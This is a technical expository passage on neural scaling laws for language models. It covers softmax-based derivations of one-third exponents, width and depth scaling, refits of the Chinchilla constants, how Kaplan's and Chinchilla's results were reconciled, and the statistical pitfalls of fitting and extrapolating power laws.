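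The mechanism for training time involves the softmax. A language model's last layer gives every token a score y_i, called a logit, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities e^(y_i)/Σ_j e^(y_j). To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must raise that token's logit far above the rest. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a single softmax layer, the "student", that learns to reproduce the probabilities of a fixed "teacher" layer. The student's weights start small, soon point in the same direction as the teacher's, and then mainly grow. During this growth, the standard deviation β of the student's logits is enough to describe its progress.

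The exponent follows in three steps, simplified here to the two highest-scoring tokens.

1. Suppose the teacher puts almost all the probability on its top token. If the gap between the student's top two logits is β·Δ, the student gives the top token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its loss on that input is ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)).
2. This loss matters only when Δ is smaller than about 1/β, that is, when the two tokens are nearly tied. Let ρ(0) be the density of inputs near Δ = 0. Substituting z = β·Δ gives an average loss of (ρ(0)/β)·∫₀^∞ ln(1 + e^(−z)) dz, which is proportional to 1/β.
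3. Training changes β at a rate proportional to −dL/dβ, and hence to 1/β². It follows that β³ grows in proportion to τ, so β grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant.

The derivation does not require a power law in the data, but it does assume that near-ties occur with nonzero density. The time exponent of one third depends on this assumption, though not on many other details of the data. If ρ(Δ) shrank in proportion to Δ near zero, the loss would fall as 1/β² and the time exponent would be 1/2. If every gap exceeded some minimum, the loss would fall exponentially in β and as 1/τ in time.

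It also holds only while β is large and still well below the teacher's value. For random logits over n tokens, "large" means above roughly √(2 ln n), or about 4.5 for a language model's vocabulary. In simulations, the loss approached a straight line on a log-log plot when the teacher was sharply peaked, but fell almost exponentially when the teacher was flatter. Liu and colleagues found the same exponent when they gave the inputs a power-law structure and when they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. To place language in this regime, they used the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Random logits would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to give entropy that low.

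### Inverse laws in width and depth

A network's width, m, is the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. Language models seem to store many more features than that, a condition called superposition, so the vectors for different features cannot all be at right angles. The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The average squared overlap between two random feature vectors is therefore also 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that this interference makes the loss of a small model fall as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

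The result depends on strong superposition. If a model represents only the most frequent features, its loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, as in the theory of quanta. The same small model can therefore behave as either family of theories predicts. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition.

For depth, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss of language models falls roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, and attributes this to averaging across layers that mostly make similar small corrections. If ℓ estimates share an error s and have independent errors with variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is s² + σ²/ℓ. According to Liu and Gore, a simplified network can instead give 1/ℓ³ if its layers trace a smooth process in ever finer steps, and they chose 1/ℓ because it matches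 language models. *Inverse Depth Scaling* acknowledges that it has no first-principles derivation and cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the averaging. Attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, normally uses a softmax. They compared softmax attention with linear attention, which has no softmax, on tasks where the model is given pairs of inputs and labels and has to predict a new label. They could set the data's spectrum, meaning how fast the variance falls from the strongest direction in the inputs to the weakest.

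When the task was to copy the label of the matching input, linear attention produced a power law in depth whose exponent depended on the spectrum, while softmax attention solved the task with one layer. When the task was to average the labels of the two closest inputs, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell roughly as one over the number of layers for every spectrum tested, including flat ones. Whether the power law in loss came from the data therefore depended on the type of attention. But the simplified softmax model's design favored inverse-depth scaling, because its layers all read the same fixed context and its output is exactly the average of their predictions. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of this scaling when they relaxed these simplifications.

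### Exponents for model size and compute

A transformer has roughly N = 12·m²·ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, the best shape minimizes c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ. Substituting ℓ = N/(12m²) and setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

c_m/m = 2·c_ℓ/ℓ

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore constant, at c_m/(2c_ℓ). If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of either one, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). For Chinchilla's models, the best ratio is about 64, and ratios from 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5%.

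To get a law for compute, Liu and Gore replace training time with data. In a single pass through the text, with a constant learning rate and batch size, the number of tokens D is proportional to τ, so the loss above the floor is

c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

Compute C is about 6·N·D, so a fixed compute budget also fixes the product of the two terms. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so at the minimum each term is √(c_N·c_D)·(6/C)^(1/6). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−1/6). Halving that loss takes 64 times the compute, compared with about 90 times for the original Chinchilla constants.

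### Checks on trained models

Liu and Gore tested the formula on the Pythia models, on 245 runs reconstructed from the Chinchilla paper, and on 404 runs from a scaling study called Farseer. In their main fits they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients and the floor. The curves follow the points closely, so the theoretical exponents are compatible with the data, but other exponents with a different floor might fit as well or better. A stronger test is to fit the exponents too and check whether they match the theoretical values. Those fits are in the appendices.

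| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Free fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The exponents for time and data agree best with the predictions. The width exponent is about two standard errors below its predicted value, and Farseer's parameter exponent is more than three below. The depth exponent is too uncertain to be much of a test. The choice of data points also favors the theory, because Liu and Gore chose which points to leave out by minimizing the uncertainty of fits with fixed exponents, then used the same points for the fits that estimated the exponents. They left out the 10 smallest datasets for Chinchilla and the 80 runs with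 the highest loss for Farseer, a fifth of its total. For Pythia, they had only six models left to estimate the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the loss floor, and they call that evidence less conclusive.

The compute law fits seven Chinchilla points almost perfectly, but each point is the minimum of a curve with assumed exponents of one third. Barkeshli and colleagues provide better evidence by interpolating the Chinchilla runs with a neural network, without assuming any power law in parameters or data. They obtained a compute exponent of 0.16, close to one sixth.

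### Attention as the bottleneck

One weakness of the one-third law was that the output layer's logits in the Pythia models stopped growing partway through training, although the loss kept falling as τ^(−1/3). Liu and colleagues had attributed this to changes in the direction of the weights, but had no derivation to support this explanation.

In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law As Attention Tries To Concentrate* (September 2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore proposed a different location for the bottleneck. They built a model with one softmax in the middle and one at the end, and found that the loss falls as τ^(−1/3) if either softmax has to learn a peaked distribution. The reason is the same as before. As β grows, the share of inputs with a near-tie shrinks as 1/β, and so does any smooth measure of error that has a bounded gradient and is zero only for a perfect match.

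In Pythia's largest model, the attention logits in some later layers grew roughly as τ^(1/3), and near-ties had a nonzero density. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's final logits directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The output layer's logits soon stopped growing, but those of some attention heads kept growing, and the error still had a tail with an exponent near one third.

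The predicted exponent is still one third, but the explanation for it has changed. The loss curves of the Pythia models had seemed to support the earlier explanation, that the output layer was the cause, so a measured exponent of one third is not enough to identify the mechanism. The growth of the logits is more informative because it differs between the two explanations.

### Do the exponents depend on the text?

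*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts data exponents of about 0.19 for TinyStories and 0.14 for WikiText. Liu and Gore expect one third for both datasets, once training has gone far enough. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different quantities.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that the analysis of the two corpora ignores the irreducible loss, and that this omission lowers the fitted exponents. A true exponent of one third would be fitted as 0.185 if the reducible loss made up about 56% of the total, and as 0.141 if it made up about 42%. The fitted exponent should then fall as the dataset grows, as it did on TinyStories. The omission would not explain why the fitted exponents match predictions made from the text, or why the curves for different context lengths collapse onto a single curve.

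The two theories also use different variables. The corpus theory is about how much can be learned from a given number of tokens, while the softmax theory is about how far the weights have moved. Runs that use each token once can't be used to distinguish the theories, because D and τ grow together. Liu and Gore think training is limited more by steps than by data, so further passes over the same text could keep lowering the loss.

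Scale is another possible explanation. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training, when predictions are still flat, and later settle at one third. But if limited data and limited training each add a term to the loss, the term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. A data term that falls as D^−0.19 would therefore come to dominate a training term that falls as D^(−1/3), which is the reverse of the order they suggest. Their account works only if the data term becomes steeper on large corpora, which remains possible because nobody has tested the corpus theory at the scale of Chinchilla.

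The random-graph experiments are hard for both families to explain. They produced power laws in loss from data that had none, and the data exponents ranged from 0.68 to 1.36. Liu and Gore's theory might not cover these graphs, because the graphs' next-token distributions may be too flat. The exponent was highest on the 50,000-node graph, where a node has about 80 neighbors. Web text is harder to exclude, and its data exponents in the same study were 0.41 and 0.51 with different training settings.

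### An experiment to separate the two families

A decisive experiment would use artificial text from a source whose entropy researchers can calculate, so that the loss floor is known rather than fitted. The source should have separate controls for how fast correlations fall with distance and how peaked the next-token distributions are. Researchers could then train the same transformers on several versions of the source, varying the number of tokens and the training time independently.

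| Change | If the data set the exponent | If the softmax sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations fall more slowly, peakedness unchanged | data exponent changes by a predictable amount | exponent stays at 1/3 and the coefficient changes |
| Next-token distributions become flatter, decay rates unchanged | exponent stays the same | loss falls faster than τ^(−1/3), unless attention is still peaked |
| More passes over the same tokens | loss levels off at a value set by D | loss keeps falling as τ^(−1/3) until the model overfits |

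The runs would have to cover a wide range of dataset sizes. Over a thousandfold increase in data, an exponent of one third cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 10, and an exponent of 0.185 cuts it by a factor of 3.6. Another test comes from Maloney and colleagues' model, in which cutting the data's spectrum short should make the loss level off earlier.

Barkeshli and colleagues have already varied one such control by making some transitions on their random graphs much more likely than others, without changing the links or introducing a power law. On the graph with 8,192 nodes, the data exponent barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. On the graph with 50,000 nodes, it fell from 1.36 to 0.85. Neither family of theories explains why the same change had such different effects.

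## What does a fit to measured points establish?

Researchers test theories of scaling laws by comparing a predicted exponent with a fitted one. But each training run yields only a final loss, and researchers have to make several decisions to get an exponent from a few dozen or a few hundred of these losses. Different decisions can change the exponent by as much as the predictions of rival theories differ.

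### From training runs to an exponent

A pure power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, so ordinary linear regression on the logarithms finds its exponent. The regression has one exact solution and needs no starting guess. It stops working when the loss has a floor, as in L = E + B·x^(−c), because only ln(L − E) is linear in ln x and the irreducible loss E is unknown. A computer then has to search for E, B and c together.

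Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula with a procedure that has become standard. It starts from 4,500 combinations of values for the five constants, adjusts each until the error stops shrinking, and keeps the best result. The error for each run is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, which is roughly a percentage error. The procedure scores these errors with the Huber loss, which squares errors up to 0.001 and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit.

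Researchers disagree about which error measure to use. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, advises against regression on logarithms because it exaggerates errors at small values. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) report in *Ambiguous Fits* that, in their experience, logarithmic errors lead to better extrapolations than errors in the loss itself.

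Leaving out the floor has a larger effect. On a log-log plot, the slope of the total loss is

−c·(L − E)/L

or the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If 40% of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.25 looks like 0.10. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting the irreducible loss can easily cut the estimated exponent by more than half. When they refitted six Pythia models with a constant, the parameter exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell almost tenfold.

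This correction affects one test of the theory of quanta, because Michaud and colleagues fitted the Pythia exponent without a constant. Doubling the exponent changes their prediction for the sizes of the token groups from k^−1.083 to about k^−1.17, which is closer to the k^−1.24 they measured.

### Three curves through the same points

The next table compares a power law, a logarithm and a power law with a floor. All three equal 1 at x = 1 and about 0.63 at x = 100.

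| x | x^−0.1 | 1 − 0.1845·log₁₀ x | 0.4 + 0.6·x^−0.207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 0.43 |

Between x = 1 and x = 100, the other two curves stay within 3% of the pure power law. At x = 1,000,000, the power law gives 0.25 and the logarithm gives −0.11, which is impossible for a loss. The logarithm crosses zero at about x = 260,000, so it must stop fitting the loss before then. It could still be the right curve up to x = 10,000, where it is already a third below the power law.

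The curve with a floor never reaches an impossible loss, and its exponent is about twice that of the pure power law. Someone who had data only up to x = 100 and assumed no floor would report an exponent of 0.1 for a system whose reducible loss has an exponent of 0.207.

More precise measurements would help tell the three curves apart. A single run near x = 10 is enough if each loss is accurate to within 0.5%, but not if the losses scatter by 3%. Measuring over a wider range of x helps more, because the curves separate quickly beyond x = 100.

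### Different constants, equally good fits

Even when researchers agree on a formula, the data may not determine its constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, using a search close to the standard one. They then looked for other values of the constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The extreme fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 in one set, 146 in another, and something in between in the other two.

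Part of this spread comes from poor optimization. To measure how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses. The search works on boxes, each of which sets a range for every constant. Within a box, the lowest values of all the constants give the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest values give the highest. If even the most favorable predictions between these bounds miss the measured losses by more than the best fit found so far, the search discards the whole box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. Measured this way, the error of the usual fits was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

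Better optimization does not remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the measured range, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. This happens because a high floor with a steep exponent resembles a low floor with a shallow one, as the table above shows.

The 1% tolerance is not a confidence level, because it does not account for how noisy the losses are. In the four real sets, each point comes from one run with one random seed, so the data do not show how much a repeated run would differ. With very precise losses, a 1% difference in fitting error might be enough to reject one of the curves.

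### The Chinchilla replication

Besiroglu and colleagues tested the best-known fit by recovering the data from a figure in the Chinchilla paper and repeating the fit. They read each run's position and color from the graphics file, which gave them the model size, compute and loss of 245 runs. The color scale has only 256 steps, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. They left five runs with unusually high losses out of their fit. The table gives their results with standard errors, followed by the results with those five runs included.

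| Constant | Original | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 ± 0.03 | 1.89 ± 0.04 |
| Parameter coefficient A | 406 | 482 ± 125 | 463 ± 145 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.34 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.02 |
| Data coefficient B | 411 | 2,085 ± 1,293 | 12,530 ± 61,650 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |

Refitting raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37. Part of the original fit's error came from rounding. A comment in the Chinchilla paper's source file gives the exponent as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the error arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer, which stops when improvements become very small, stopped too early.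 One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

The same mistake made the stated confidence intervals too narrow. According to the original fit, the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably made fewer than 500. Such intervals usually come from refitting many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the constants vary. The optimizer stopped almost immediately on each resample, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval is about 50 times as wide.

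The two sets of constants give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 nats originally and 1.97 after the refit. But the reducible part is 0.25 nats with the original constants, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute, while with the new ones it is 0.16 nats and halving it takes about 49 times. Fits that give nearly the same total loss can therefore lead to quite different conclusions about how much of it more compute could remove.

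The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues resolves a contradiction in the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of parameters and data in three ways, and the fitted formula disagreed with the other two. It implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although they trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice on balancing parameters and data still holds when the analysis is perturbed. But the refit narrows the best ratio only to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10^26 operations or more.

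The five excluded runs matter almost as much as the optimizer error. They had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain the high losses. These runs are only 2% of the data points, but including them raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and leaves the data coefficient almost undetermined, with a standard error five times its value.

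### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

The best-known disagreement in this field is over how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data, and fitting errors do not explain it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla paper, found C^0.50. With 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the data, while Hoffmann's gives about 32 times as much of each. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 and of several later models.

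Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. The learning rate normally declines during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the decline to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, starting from a setup close to Kaplan's and correcting one difference after another.

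| Training setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | R², RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

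The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88, before the group adjusted it for batch size (the amount of text per training step).

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the computation in the model's last layer. In Porian and colleagues' models, this omission understates total computation by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero, also distorted the result. It lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, longer than the best total training length for many small models. Small models needed extra data to get past it, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the distortion to a decline in learning rate that was not matched to each run, but matching it made little difference.

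R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. It was at least 0.993 at every stage and highest at the stage with the largest exponent. With the setup close to Kaplan's, the exponent's 95% confidence interval on RefinedWeb was 0.82 to 0.85, well above the final value of 0.50. The interval reflects scatter around the line, but not the effect of a warmup that is too long for small models. The exponent of a nearly perfect straight-line fit can therefore still depend on how the group trained its models.

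*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the gap to how each group counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which encode vocabulary and position. These grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest grow as the cube of the width if its proportions stay the same. The total is therefore

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings and ω is about 47,500 for Chinchilla's models. The two terms are equal when N is about 10 million. If the best total size follows a power law in compute, the best N cannot, because the relation between the two counts changes with size.

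Over a limited range, N can still look like a power law. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range and fitted a straight line to the best ones. They got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78 from two versions of the Chinchilla constants. They also trained five small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same shift in two-layer transformers.

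The two explanations overlap but differ in how much they attribute to the count. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, including the last layer in the count accounts for less than half of the total change, and the rest comes from how they trained the models. The explanations differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started near the raw 0.88. Both groups found that learning-rate decay had little effect.

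### What published studies report

Outsiders could trace these errors only because they could reconstruct the data or repeat the experiments, which most studies make difficult. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a power law or another quantified scaling law.

| Information given | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the authors fitted the curve | 28 |
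| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Many papers did not give the number of points behind each fit, and most that did used fewer than 50. Only 13 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. Most papers did not meaningfully check their law, and those that did mainly compared its predictions with the results of models a few orders of magnitude larger.

Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of training runs, varying one decision at a time. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants returned almost the same constants, but a search from the full grid of starting points found a better fit. A researcher who starts from a published law can therefore appear to confirm it even when other constants fit better.

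The choice of runs had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted formula gave a best ratio below 18 for large budgets, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it gave one above 22. Kaplan's joint formula, fitted to their data, implied that the best training set is a single token. They found no procedure that guarantees a good fit, and instead proposed a checklist of what authors should report.

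### Comparing a power law with its rivals

Statisticians have stricter rules for a related problem. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, consider quantities such as the populations of cities, where the claim is that the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α). They recommend three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent α and the smallest value x_min above which the law holds. For a known x_min, choose the α that makes the observed values most probable.
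2. Test whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted law, and reject it if the p-value is 0.1 or lower.
3. Compare the law with alternatives, such as an exponential or a log-normal distribution, by the probability that each assigns to the data.

"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tests its method for estimating exponents on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The method recovered 2.49 for whole-number data and 2.50 for continuous data, while fitting a straight line to the logarithms of a histogram gave between 1.2 and 1.5. The paper also examines 24 real datasets previously suspected of following power laws, and rules out a power law for some of them.

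Most of this procedure does not apply to scaling laws. For continuous data, the estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min)

where the x_i are n values drawn from the distribution. In a scaling study, x is a model size or a compute budget that the researchers chose. The formula would describe their choice of models and ignore the losses altogether. The standard warning against straight lines on log-log plots has the same limit. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, which Li and colleagues cite against regression on logarithms, calls such fits potentially "grossly erroneous", but it is about distributions.

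A power law can still be compared with rival forms, since any two curves can be judged on the same losses. The rivals should include the curves that most resemble a power law over the measured range, such as a logarithm, a power law with a different floor and a broken power law. The comparison is also fairer on runs left out of the fit, because a curve with more constants can nearly always match the fitted runs better.

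Barkeshli and colleagues made this kind of comparison on the Chinchilla data. They fitted 80% of the runs, predicted the other 20%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. A small neural network and a kernel method, neither of which assumes a power law, had roughly half the mean squared error of the Chinchilla formula. So the formula is not the most accurate description of these runs within their range, though it has the advantage of interpretable constants. The test does not show which method would do better on larger models, because the random splits put runs of every size in both the fitted and the predicted sets.

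### The power law of practice

Comparing a power law with rival curves can also mislead if researchers use averaged data. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that when people practice a task, the time per attempt falls as a power of the number of attempts. Their examples ranged from tracing shapes in a mirror to making cigars. They compared the power law with exponential and hyperbolic curves and judged it the best general description. Psychologists came to call it the power law of practice, and later theorists of skill, such as Gordon Logan in 1988, treated it as a fact that their theories had to predict.

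The main rival was the exponential. With T for the time per attempt, n for the number of attempts and A for the fastest time the person can reach, the two laws are

- power law: T = A + B·n^(−c)
- exponential: T = A + B·e^(−rn)

Under the exponential law, each attempt removes the same share of the remaining excess time, T − A. Under the power law, attempt n removes a share of about c/n, so the 100th attempt removes one-tenth the share that the 10th does. The two laws therefore describe different kinds of learning, even where their curves look alike.

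In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort objected that the evidence for the power law came from averaged data. Averaging exponentials with different rates can produce a curve close to a power law, as happens with repeated attempts at a set of problems. They fitted power laws and exponentials to 40 datasets from 24 experiments, with 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged dataset, and averaging shifted the results toward the power law.

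In 2018 the same three psychologists and Nathan Evans proposed a more flexible law than the exponential, because some people improve slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Neither a power law nor an exponential allows for that slow start. The power law had lasted for decades as a description of how individuals learn, even though much of the evidence described only the average of a group.

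A language model's loss is also an average over different kinds of text. A good fit to that average does not show that the loss on any particular kind of text follows the same curve, just as a good fit to the average in Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset does not show that its subtasks were learned abruptly. The exponent may also depend partly on the mixture of texts in the test set, so the same models could give a different exponent on a different mixture.

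## How far beyond the measured range does each approach reach?

Using a fitted curve to predict a larger training run assumes that whatever shapes the curve stays the same outside the measured range. The fit can't support this assumption, because all its data points come from inside that range. A derivation relies instead on other assumptions, such as that correlations in text decay as a power law, and the derived law holds as long as they do. Researchers can sometimes check these assumptions at a larger scale before anyone trains a larger model.

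How much of a derivation's premise can be checked in advance depends on what the premise is. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* relies on token correlations and entropies. Measuring the correlations over a wider range requires only a larger corpus. The entropies come from the losses of trained models, so checking them at a larger scale takes much the same training runs as checking the law itself.

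### When two forms fit equally well

Bayes' rule shows what decides a forecast when the data do not. For two candidate forms, A and B, it states

P(A | data)/P(B | data) = [P(A)/P(B)] · [P(data | A)/P(data | B)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, or how plausible the two forms were relative to each other before anyone saw the data. The second compares how probable each form made the data. If both forms made the data equally probable, the second ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A forecast outside the measured range averages the two forms' predictions, weighted by their probabilities, so it depends on the prior.

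The power law x^−0.1 and the logarithm that nearly matched it up to x = 100, for example, give 0.40 and 0.26 at x = 10,000. Someone who gives the power law a probability of 50% should forecast 0.33, while someone who gives it 90% should forecast 0.38 and someone who gives it 10% should forecast 0.28. More runs below x = 100 will bring these forecasts closer together only if the runs are precise enough to tell the curves apart.

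A derivation can change the prior, because evidence for its premises counts before any training run. It can also change the second ratio if it predicts the exponent. A form with a free exponent is compatible with many results, so each result has a low probability under it. On TinyStories, the predicted exponent was 0.185 ± 0.013, and the fitted exponent had a 95% interval of 0.177 to 0.195. This result is about 29 times as probable under the theory as under a rival that treats every exponent from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the rival allows only exponents up to 0.5, the factor drops to about 14. Either factor is substantial support for the mechanism, but only over the range in which it operates.

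### The cost of an uncertain exponent

Suppose that the law is y = a·x^c and that its height at the edge of the measured range is known exactly. At a point k factors of ten beyond the edge, y has changed by a factor of 10^(kc). If the exponent is wrong by δ, the prediction is wrong by a factor of

10^(k(c+δ))/10^(kc) = 10^(kδ)

The table applies this to exponents from earlier sections. The first three values of δ are standard errors.

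| Source of δ | δ | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted exponent, WikiText, first 5 points | 0.006 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Derived exponent, TinyStories | 0.013 | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Derived exponent, WikiText | 0.025 | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Gap between the two Chinchilla data exponents | 0.09 | 23% | 51% | 129% |

On WikiText, the derived exponent is about four times as uncertain as the fitted one, because the errors in its two measured inputs carry over. A derivation from measured inputs therefore may not give a more precise forecast than a fit. An exponent derived without measured inputs, such as the value of 1/3 from the softmax, has no such measurement error, but it is exactly right only if all its premises hold.

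The consequences look larger when measured by the data needed to reach a given loss. With the derived WikiText exponent of 0.141, halving the reducible loss takes about 136 times the data. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes this to 65 or 394 times. Halving takes 2^(1/c) times the data, where c is the exponent, so a small exponent magnifies any error.

For a fit, δ also depends on the width of the measured range. If n runs are evenly spaced over w factors of ten and scatter around the line by s on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard error of the slope is about

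δ = s·√12/(w·√n)

Twelve runs spanning two orders of magnitude, with a scatter of 2.3% (s = 0.01), give an exponent error of δ = 0.005, which becomes an error of about 5% in a prediction four orders of magnitude away. Widening the range to four orders of magnitude would halve the exponent's error, as would using four times as many runs over the original range. But the formula assumes a straight line, so it accounts for noise and not for a change in slope.

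### Where a derived law should change

A derivation can sometimes show where the law will stop holding. Cagnetta and colleagues measured β, the exponent of the correlation decay, in WikiText only up to about 32 tokens, where the slope changes, because the usable context in their experiments fell within that distance. If β takes a new value β₂ beyond it, the exponent of the loss should change from γ/(2β) to γ/(2β₂) once the usable context exceeds that distance. Provided that γ stays the same, the exponent of the loss would rise if the correlations decay more slowly there and fall if they decay faster.

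The theory also indicates roughly when this change should happen, whereas a straight line fitted to the existing losses would not predict it. The data needed to use a context of n tokens grow as n^(2β), so using 32 tokens takes about 680 times as much data as using only the previous token. Models trained on the largest datasets in the study had a usable context of a few tens of tokens, so the change is expected just beyond the measured range. Ten times as much data should make the usable context 3.4 times as long, which is enough to test the prediction.

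The theory also implies that, on TinyStories, doubling the model's maximum context should postpone the limit set by that maximum until the dataset is about 3.4 times as large. Other theories have different limits, such as the rarest word in Hutter's model and the end of the data's spectrum in the model of Maloney and colleagues.

### Changing the law by pruning the data

Most scaling laws describe models trained on randomly chosen examples. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) derives what happens when someone selects the examples instead. It analyzes the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "student" perceptron learns from examples that a "teacher" perceptron labels. With P random examples, the student's error falls as 1/P. As the student's boundary approaches the teacher's, the two disagree on fewer inputs, and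 a random example rarely adds new information.

When training uses only the fraction f of examples closest to the teacher's boundary, which are the hardest to classify, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept. If f is fixed, the error then returns to the 1/P law. If f shrinks as the original collection grows, the error keeps falling at least exponentially. This exponential law applies to the number of examples kept, not the number collected, so each addition to a small training set requires a much larger collection to choose from. When the original collection is small, keeping the easiest examples works better.

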